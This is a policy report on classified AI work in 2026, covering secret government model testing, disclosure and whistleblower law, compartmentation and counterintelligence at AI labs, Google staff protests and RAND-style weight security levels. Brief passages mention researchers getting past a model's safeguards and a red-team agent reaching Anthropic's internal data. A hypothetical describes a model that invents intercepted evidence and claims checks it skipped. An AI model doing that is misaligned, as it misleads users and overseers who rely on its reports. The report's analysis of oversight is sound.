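Objections have come from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek have helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). Josh Hawley, another Republican, supported the executive order but told Roll Call (2026) that he would make reporting and monitoring mandatory.

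In August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, asked for the standards the administration uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. In their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), they requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This is a sensible approach because it lets officials protect particular secrets without withholding the whole answer. MeriTalk reported that the senators also wanted Congress to write a public framework into law.

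*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right made a similar request in September. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the effort, compared the review to bank regulation, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, objected that outsiders couldn't learn the criteria, which companies were covered or the reasoning behind a decision.

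A company that hasn't seen the framework may also decline to join because it doesn't know what it would be agreeing to. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes this worry in the industry. The companies that decline would probably be smaller or newer, and may have less experience of handling dangerous models.

A columnist at Semafor agreed that secrecy harms public confidence but suspected that the government had little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to evaluate these models well. The Brennan Center raised a related doubt about CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, which is one of the agencies setting up the tests. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under this administration. Secrecy would hide any weaknesses in the tests from the public, along with anything dangerous.

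### What do disclosure laws require?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

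The law lets a company redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Suppose the NNSA finds that a new model gives useful advice on one step in making a nuclear weapon. The published report might contain a blank under "nuclear risks", with a note that the company has removed a government test result for national security reasons. A reader would still know that a test had taken place. If the test's existence were also classified, the law would let the company omit the note too.

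The company is the first to decide what to redact. California's attorney general can investigate, but the state's lawyers would need clearances and federal cooperation to check a classified passage. This gives a company some opportunity to call an embarrassing result sensitive. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that wrote "no concerns" despite a bad classified result would be taking a legal risk.

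The law also excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer needn't assess what might go wrong when the military uses its model lawfully. Where the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract, it doesn't apply. A custom model like Claude Gov might count as a substantially modified version that needs its own report, but a contract that forbade publishing the report would probably override that requirement.

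European rules are more open about the process. A published law lets the EU's AI Office demand documents from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the American order's threshold, which outsiders cannot see. European law doesn't help much with government-only models, however, because the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

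### Can a cleared employee warn the public?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns in public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. A few weeks earlier, after a public outcry, OpenAI had released former employees from agreements not to criticize it.

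OpenAI can release employees from its own agreements, but it can't release a cleared engineer from her agreement with the government. Suppose she is supporting a model on a Top Secret network and finds that it sometimes invents intercepted messages and cites them as evidence. She could sign a public letter calling in general terms for better testing of military AI, but she couldn't disclose what she had seen, which is what would make people take the letter seriously.

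An employee with access to sensitive compartmented information must submit her writing for prepublication review if it might draw on that information or describe related activities. This duty lasts for life and covers fiction. Under the standard agreement, the government should respond within 30 working days, or about six weeks. Reviewers may remove only classified information, not criticism. But if the review takes the full six weeks, a warning about a model that goes into use next week will be published after the model is already in use.

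Skipping the review is risky even if the text contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over his profits because he had broken his agreement.

She can lawfully take the problem to people authorised to hear it. The law that protects defence contractors' employees from reprisal excludes work for the intelligence agencies, so she would rely on separate intelligence whistleblower laws. These let contractors' employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, she can go to the committees herself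 after telling the agency and following its instructions for contacting them securely.

An urgent concern includes a serious problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information, but excludes differences of opinion about policy. Invented intercepts seem to qualify. An employee's belief that the agency is relying on AI too quickly probably doesn't, and neither does a worry about the model her company is training in San Francisco, unless the model affects an intelligence activity.

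The channel can also fail. In 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence initially withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible and urgent. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but courts generally won't review an agency's judgment that someone is unfit to hold one. An engineer whose job depends on her clearance may well decide reporting a concern isn't worth the risk of losing it.

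SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to a federal authority, California's attorney general or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't permit them to disclose classified information, so a cleared engineer would have to leave classified evidence out of a report to the state. The protection is more useful to a colleague who finds the same danger in the public version of the model.

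If a model on a classified network invents sources and the public model does too, the company can investigate the fault in the public model and publish its findings without mentioning the classified network. It can't do this if the fault appears only in the government version or only with classified documents.

### How much does secrecy protect?

Some details would help attackers. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is useful until the company fixes the weakness, and a correct answer about weapon design may be useful for decades. Even a test question can reveal which technical problem a weapons expert considers important.

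An attacker gains little from knowing that the NNSA tested a model, how many questions it asked or whether the company changed the model afterwards. An attacker might learn from a score which company's model to try first, but anyone with access to the public models can find that out by trying them.

The loss of outside checking is more serious, because company and government testers miss things. The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers were able to get past them because they had access to the model. A government-only model has far fewer people looking for its faults, and they can't compare their findings in public.

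On balance, there is a strong case for withholding working attacks, weapons information and test questions, but a weak one for withholding the existence of a test, its general conclusion or the rules of the review. Much of what is now kept secret falls into the second group.

The simplest remedy is an unclassified summary. Intelligence agencies already write versions of their reports with the sources and methods removed to share the conclusions more widely. The NNSA could state whether a model gave meaningful help beyond what is already public, whether the company fixed the problem, and whether the agency retested the model. This would take a paragraph in a system card. The agency would have to publish a summary for every model, though, or readers would take a missing one as a sign of failure.

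CAISI disclosed that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but not how many had found a serious problem or delayed a release. Publishing those two counts each year would show whether the reviews ever change anything, without revealing anything about a particular model.

Secrecy could also have a time limit. For instance, the government and the company could agree to publish a finding 90 days after a fix, unless an official explained in writing why the finding was still dangerous. The software industry already handles many security flaws this way. A time limit wouldn't suit weapons information, which no software update can make safe.

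The government could clear outside reviewers to examine results that have to stay secret. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can already appoint cleared lawyers from outside the government to argue against a surveillance request. Experts at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratories check each other's weapons, which is closer to technical review. A small panel of academics could examine a company's classified tests in the same way and publish a judgement on whether the tests were adequate.

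Cleared reviewers would be an imperfect substitute for public scrutiny. The government would choose them, could withdraw their clearances and would decide what they needed to know. They would also have to be US citizens, which rules out many of the best researchers. If they disagreed with the company, they might be able to say so but not explain why. A panel of these reviewers would be worth having only if its members had fixed terms, access to the raw results and the right to publish their conclusion, with the agency allowed to remove only secrets.

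The companies' September accord with the White House might provide another check. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that officials met executives on 3 December to set deadlines. An auditor without clearances couldn't examine classified deployments, but could check whether the company's public statements about its safety testing match its unclassified records.

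## How does classified work change the way researchers work together?

A company that keeps test results from the public may also have to keep them from most of its own researchers. AI companies have become more secretive internally since 2024, but it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from classified work. They also want to hide discoveries from competitors and protect model weights from foreign spies. Either goal could lead to locked rooms and small teams, even at a company with no military customers.

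Meta isn't among the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, but its Superintelligence Lab works in a Menlo Park building that other staff can't enter, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized by Constantin. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Commercial rivalry and fear of spies therefore seem enough to separate researchers from their colleagues.

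A few of the changes come from the government. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine cryptography research to a small team, which would limit who can work with whom. Cleared engineers inside the NSA can't tell most of their colleagues what they do there. In other cases, there is rarely public evidence of why a company restricted access to particular work.

### Tents, turnstiles and former spies

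OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, according to the same investigation, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. At OpenAI, a tent is a group of people who may discuss a secret project only with each other. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had used tents while developing its o1 model in 2024. That was more than a year before OpenAI agreed to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the agreement can't be the original reason for the tents. OpenAI also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

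The company has recruited from the CIA. In August 2025, it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Unlike the former officials on boards and advisory councils, these people handle security day to day.

Revelio Labs, which tracks companies' workforces, counted how many people AI companies had hired for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives the figures:

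| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

The figures count new hires in a type of job. They don't show how many of these people have clearances, how many have since left or whether any of them deals with classified work. Some of the increase probably reflects how fast the companies are growing.

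In 2026, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from its networks and bringing in OpenAI's, but counterintelligence hiring grew about 2.4 times at both companies. This suggests that fear of spies explains the hiring better than classified contracts do. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small and Anthropic kept some secret work, such as its work for the NSA.

OpenAI has advertised for a senior global security investigator with a US security clearance and at least eight years' experience, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The base salary is $230,400 to $500,000. A cleared investigator could presumably receive a classified warning about an employee and open an inquiry without being able to tell the employee's manager why.

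### The case for more control

On 13 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in its offices. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* that the company had asked its own AI models to identify the device. The FBI arrested a Saudi employee, 35-year-old engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, over the device. Prosecutors accuse him of wrapping it in toilet paper and hiding it behind a television in an executive conference room.

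According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was reportedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the defendant has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer.

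The accusation, if true, is a good reason to control who can enter executives' meeting rooms, but a weaker reason to stop researchers from reading each other's work, because prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing research.

A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), gives a stronger reason for separating projects. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had complained about OpenAI's security since before it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

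OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, the sources said. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Much of the company's research documentation was also on GitHub and Slack, widely used services for sharing code and messages.

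OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that its shared repository does not contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive documents. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one source. If so, OpenAI must have thought the problem was serious, because those engineers could have been improving its products. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

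AI companies have also had secrets stolen. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure to benefit China. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and stole details of its technology, according to Huxiu. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company trained and stored its models. But a forum where researchers explain their ideas is useful to thieves as well as to the researchers.

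Restricting who can see information inside a company doesn't help if the discussions are in another company's software. Cathedral, a security start-up, attacked the personnel, customer-management and IT software that Anthropic gets from other companies, as part of a programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses in Anthropic's defences. Within 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, salaries and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test involved only a limited set of systems and did not reach its model weights or code.

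### How can compartments slow research and hide errors?

Researchers often solve a problem with something a colleague learned on another project. An engineer whose training run keeps failing might search the shared code, find that another team had the same fault a month ago and copy the solution in an afternoon. If the other team's project is in a closed compartment, she finds nothing. She can't ask for the solution either, because she doesn't know it exists, so she may spend two weeks working it out herself.

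A company can reduce this problem by letting a few senior researchers see every project and tell teams when they should talk. This works reasonably well for commercial secrets, because a manager can admit someone to a project in minutes, but much worse for classified information, because the government controls access.

Classification could hide a safety problem. Suppose a cleared team tests a model on pairs of intelligence reports that contradict each other. The model often claims to have checked both reports when it has opened only one. This happens only with reports in a particular format, which is classified. Uncleared colleagues who train the model could probably correct the fault, but the cleared team can tell them only that the model sometimes claims to have done checks it skipped.

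The training team tries to reproduce the fault with newspaper articles, but the model does every check correctly, so the team has nothing to study and moves on. A month later, a hospital complains that the public version claimed to have compared two sets of patient notes when it hadn't. The training team treats this as an isolated mistake because it doesn't know that the cleared team has 200 similar examples.

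The cleared team can read the hospital's complaint, since it isn't classified, and might notice the connection. It would still need permission to explain the connection to the people who could fix the model.

The best way around this is to write unclassified, fictional reports that trigger the same fault. Someone who has seen the real reports has to write them, and an official has to agree that they reveal nothing classified. This can take a day or several months, depending largely on the official.

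Smaller groups are also worse at catching mistakes. If 20 reviewers each have a 10% chance of noticing a flaw in an experiment, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 88%. With three cleared reviewers, the chance falls to 27%. The cleared reviewers may be better than average because they know how the customer uses the model, but each would need about a 50% chance of noticing the flaw to match the larger group.

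### Talking to outsiders

Safety researchers also exchange ideas with people at other companies and universities. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, saying they had violated its rules for handling sensitive information.

Huxiu, citing foreign press reports, says that OpenAI's security team searched three researchers' personal phones during a leak inquiry. The team found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The messages no longer existed, and all three deny leaking anything. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

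Outsiders can't tell who is right, and nothing public suggests that classified information was involved. The dismissals may still affect how other researchers behave. The three said in an open letter that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Researchers who aren't sure what the rules allow may decide not to message a friend at Google about a safety problem, even if their employer wouldn't have objected.

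Fear of spies is similarly affecting conferences, where researchers from rival companies meet. IANS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have given staff advice ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad.

### What did wartime secrecy do to invention?

No public study measures how much compartmentation has harmed an AI company. The best comparison is probably Gross (2023), *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, which examines secrecy orders on American patent applications in the Second World War. The patent office issued orders on more than 11,000 applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and cancelled the orders en masse when the war ended.

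This sudden end lets researchers compare a period of secrecy with a period without it. Gross found that companies shifted their patenting away from the classes of technology in which they had received orders, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders ended.

Secrecy also reduced both commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*. But the policy seems to have achieved its purpose of keeping the technology out of public view.

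In an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). Most of the secrecy orders ended together, so the 1940 inventions had generally stayed secret for years longer. Other inventors may have found them less useful by the time they could read about them. The 1945 inventions may also have been newer or better, so secrecy might not explain the whole difference.

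The study applies only loosely to AI companies. A secrecy order withheld the patent and also barred the inventor from disclosing the invention, so a company may have left a field because it couldn't make money there rather than because its engineers couldn't talk to each other. Gross also studied companies' patents, not cooperation between colleagues, and AI companies rely much more on keeping their methods secret than on patenting them.

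The most relevant finding seems to be that the effect is long-lasting, since people who leave a field because of secrecy may not return when the secrecy ends. A cryptographer at Anthropic who switches subjects during the current pause might have built a new career by the time the government lifts it.

### The protests at Google

Classified work can also divide researchers who never use classified networks, because they help build the general-purpose models that run on them. The best-documented dispute is at Google.

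Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, began organizing colleagues in February 2026. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how he collected about 250 of their signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In March, Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on government contracts. A review body would advise on each contract, and a yearly report to AI staff would list every case in which management had overruled that body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

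On 27 April, Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified military work, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). More than 580 people signed it, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web. The total soon passed 600, and a DeepMind researcher later put it at around 1,000, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

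Google signed the agreement anyway. Turner learned about it from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. and says Google never announced it internally. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, answered the employees' concerns the day after the letter. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military. The DeepMind researcher said the internal memo about military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

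Turner objected that Google could not veto the Pentagon's uses and had promised to change its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, read the terms similarly, saying Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

### Who resigned?

Turner left Google over the agreement. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June. Dean had left by early August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

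Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch, an AI researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little insight into them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews.

Liguori, a research engineer, joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She is an Italian living in London, so she would not ordinarily have qualified for a US clearance and could have improved a model for years without being allowed to learn how the Pentagon used it.

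Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it reviews government contracts through a consistent process, gives staff safe channels to raise concerns and forbids retaliation.

OpenAI's staff also objected to its agreement with the Pentagon. Nolan reports that at least one unnamed senior employee resigned and that customers organized boycotts. Altman apologized for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and went back to the Pentagon for stronger terms on surveillance. Since customers and staff complained at the same time, it is hard to know whose objections mattered more.

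### Why did the protests achieve so little at Google?

In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested and several resigned. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Laura Nolan also thinks layoffs have made workers less powerful.

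Google may have had other reasons for closing these channels. But if she is right, military work changed how its researchers talk to each other, because management closed them to prevent another revolt. The closures would also make it harder for employees on different teams to discuss ordinary research.

Management still turns down some military work. Turner writes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. An agreement that allows any lawful use is much harder to review this way, because when Google signs it, the company doesn't know what the Pentagon will do with the model.

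### Employees who support the work

Employees who approve of classified work have little reason to write open letters, so it is hard to know how many there are. Some have shown support by taking part. Engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic work inside government agencies, and Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, joined the Army Reserve.

Google's parent company had roughly 190,000 employees at the start of 2026, so 1,000 signatures would be about 0.5% of them. The others didn't necessarily agree with management. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff hadn't heard about the agreement and some didn't know about the letter. Others may have been afraid to sign. An anonymous survey would be much better evidence of what employees think, but no frontier company has published one on classified work.

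Hassabis has defended working with governments as a way to help democratic values prevail, and some employees presumably agree. If the United States will use AI for defence anyway, it may be safer for careful researchers to help than to leave the work to others. Turner replies that a company can supply a democratic government for some purposes and refuse others. He also doubts that researchers gain much influence by staying at the company, since Google's agreement contained no binding limits even though staff had objected for months.

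## How much of a frontier company could be brought inside the clearance system?

Most employees of a frontier company can probably still do their jobs without a clearance, but several proposals would extend clearances, or something like them, much further into the company. The smallest would clear a few employees so they can hear about threats, and the largest would move whole research programmes into secure sites under government direction.

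All of them assume that AI companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign state. The Washington Times (June 2024) reported on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, which had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. They described colleagues working on laptops at Starbucks. One security official reportedly wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled his company's work, but a thief might not release a model that revealed the theft. The story is second-hand, Gladstone didn't name the company, and security has changed a lot since then.

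### A few cleared employees

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals". It also asked for classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to warn each other about hackers and malicious uses of models. Power companies, banks and other critical industries already have centres for sharing such warnings.

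Anthropic expected very powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027. It argued that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously undermine American export controls, because the thief would get a model trained with the computing power those controls were meant to deny.

This proposal would cover perhaps a dozen people in each company, mainly security staff and a few executives. It would help against attacks that the government knows about and the company doesn't. Most researchers wouldn't notice any difference, and the company would lose little speed or openness. It works best when a cleared employee can act on a warning without explaining it, for example by blocking an internet address or replacing a brand of network equipment.

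A company without a classified contract can't sponsor these people, but an agency can. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for some employees of companies that run critical infrastructure. The White House's July 2025 AI plan, for which Anthropic had written its submission, proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI. Any speed-up in clearances for AI staff isn't visible in the published averages, which were still about eight months for Top Secret in September 2026.

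### Vetting people who can reach the model weights

A bigger step would be to vet everyone who could steal a model. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

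At level 4, a company occasionally tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. At level 5, it protects weights to a standard equivalent to the government's for Top Secret and SCI material. Nobody enters the most sensitive areas unsupervised, and the company provides personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

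The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial solution, RAND proposed letting researchers work with a model through software that prevents them from copying it.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned level 5 into draft rules. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft has in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, and an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, and the demands on staff accumulate:

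| Sensitivity level | What the company asks of the employee |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire; a standard nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references; notice of travel; acceptance that critical operations need two people |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the company |

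The company rescreens level 1 staff every 18 months and level 5 staff every 13 months. Level 5 staff may enter the secure zones without an escort, but at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including level 4 staff, needs a level 5 escort.

These rules could affect many more people than the few who handle weights. The draft puts every access point to the protected network inside a secure zone, and the company is expected to develop models on that network. If 300 researchers needed the network every day and 30 of them had level 5 status, each of the 30 would have to escort nine colleagues all day. A company would have to vet most of its researchers to the highest level or move much of their work elsewhere.

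The work would also slow down. The secure zones have no wireless devices and normally no windows. Researchers can't write and run code interactively where the weights are kept, because the company must test and approve every program first. The draft allows faster experiments elsewhere on the network.

A company could adopt this system without anyone on its staff getting a government clearance. Its own chief security officer would approve the secure zones. The draft seems to allow foreign staff, since it raises the question of how to screen them to an equivalent standard. It also leaves open whether private vetting is good enough, whether a company's approval of its own building means much, and how far employers in California and Illinois can monitor staff.

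No frontier company is publicly known to have reached security level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to let American AI companies switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building mock level 5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, with a target of 2028. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings.

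### Why protecting the weights may not be enough

A rival that learns how to train a model can build its own instead of stealing one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such methods are recorded in code and documents and known to researchers, and some are simple enough to reveal in a short conversation.

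The study identifies 44 ways to steal them. The experts it consulted considered human spying highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Carelessness is also a major risk, because an employee may reveal too much at a conference or over dinner.

The first two levels of protection in the study are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules on who may know what and a programme for detecting insiders, and companies can probably start on it today without government help. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These requirements would apply to anyone who knows an important method, which could mean most of the research staff.

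This would be a serious disadvantage in a field that moves so quickly. If the historical trend continues, better methods will halve the computing power needed for a given result in about the time it takes to get a Top Secret clearance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say that companies should accept this disadvantage, and they leave each company to decide which ideas are worth protecting and from whom.

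### High-security government computing sites

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 is based on the premise that government staff have worse AI than the public does. It gave officials until 3 September 2026 to plan enough computing power for the national security agencies. The plan should include new high-security AI computing sites and a range for testing AI on national security tasks. Public evidence doesn't make clear whether officials finished the plan, and the sites depend on funding from Congress.

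The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the sites will "run future AI systems at scale". They sound like places for agencies to use finished models rather than for companies to do research. Such sites would protect the government's questions, the models' answers and any copies of the weights stored there. They would mainly affect government users and the cleared engineers who install and maintain the models. Most researchers could work as before. However, a site that can run the largest models could probably also train them, so a later administration might use it for research.

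Finding enough cleared people with the right skills could be difficult. NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) warns that slow clearances, conflicts over intellectual property and higher private salaries would make the reserve hard to set up.

### Whole research programmes under government direction

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He expected the core research team, a few hundred people, to move to a secure site, and the companies to stay involved through something like a joint venture or a defence contract.

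Aschenbrenner's essay is both a forecast and an argument. He thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that "no startup can handle superintelligence". On this view, only a state can protect the research from another state, so the researchers need clearances and should work in a SCIF. Aschenbrenner has founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he has a financial interest in how people see AGI, but that doesn't make his argument about security wrong.

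The idea has some official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a Gladstone AI study, warned that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. The study drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers.

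The project would lose many researchers under today's clearance rules. On the rough assumptions used earlier for a team of 1,000, between 21% and 49% of technical staff aren't US citizens. A project that wanted 300 technical staff would therefore lose 63 to 147 of them. The Manhattan Project was more flexible. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. The government could make exceptions again, but each one would weaken the case for excluding other foreign researchers.

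Those who did join couldn't take their work home or discuss it with most of their former colleagues, and those with access to SCI would face prepublication review for life. Outsiders would learn very little about the most powerful models in the country.

No such project is publicly known. The NSA's reported requests about cryptography come closest, but the researchers involved still work for the companies, and the government doesn't direct the rest of their work.

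### Do clearances stop insiders?

Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied NSA secrets as a contractor. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had already agreed to spy for Cuba when she started work there in 1985, and investigators didn't arrest her until 2001. RAND cites Hanssen and Montes in its review of how attackers might steal model weights.

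Montes memorized secrets at work and typed them up at home, so a ban on removing files wouldn't have stopped her. Similarly, an AI researcher could easily remember a better way to train a frontier model, though nobody could memorize the model's weights.

These cases prove that a clearance isn't enough, but they can't show how well clearances work overall. They leave out the spies investigators turned away and those who never applied because they expected to fail. Nobody has published a count of either group. The government refuses so few applicants that the clearance process probably deters more spies than it rejects.

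Supporters of clearances argue that they make infiltration harder. This is convincing for impostors, who would need a false history that could survive record checks and interviews with former neighbours, but less so for people who turn against an employer later, as Hanssen and Snowden did. Continuous vetting wouldn't necessarily detect a change in someone's views, though it might detect unexplained money or foreign travel.

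Supporters also point to the legal penalties. Lying on the government's questionnaire is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a company's version usually risks only losing the job. But the penalties for leaking classified information apply only if the information is classified, and giving a researcher a clearance doesn't make her company's model weights classified. The law already punishes people who steal unclassified research. Linwei Ding's conviction for taking Google's secrets didn't depend on a clearance, and economic espionage for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison.

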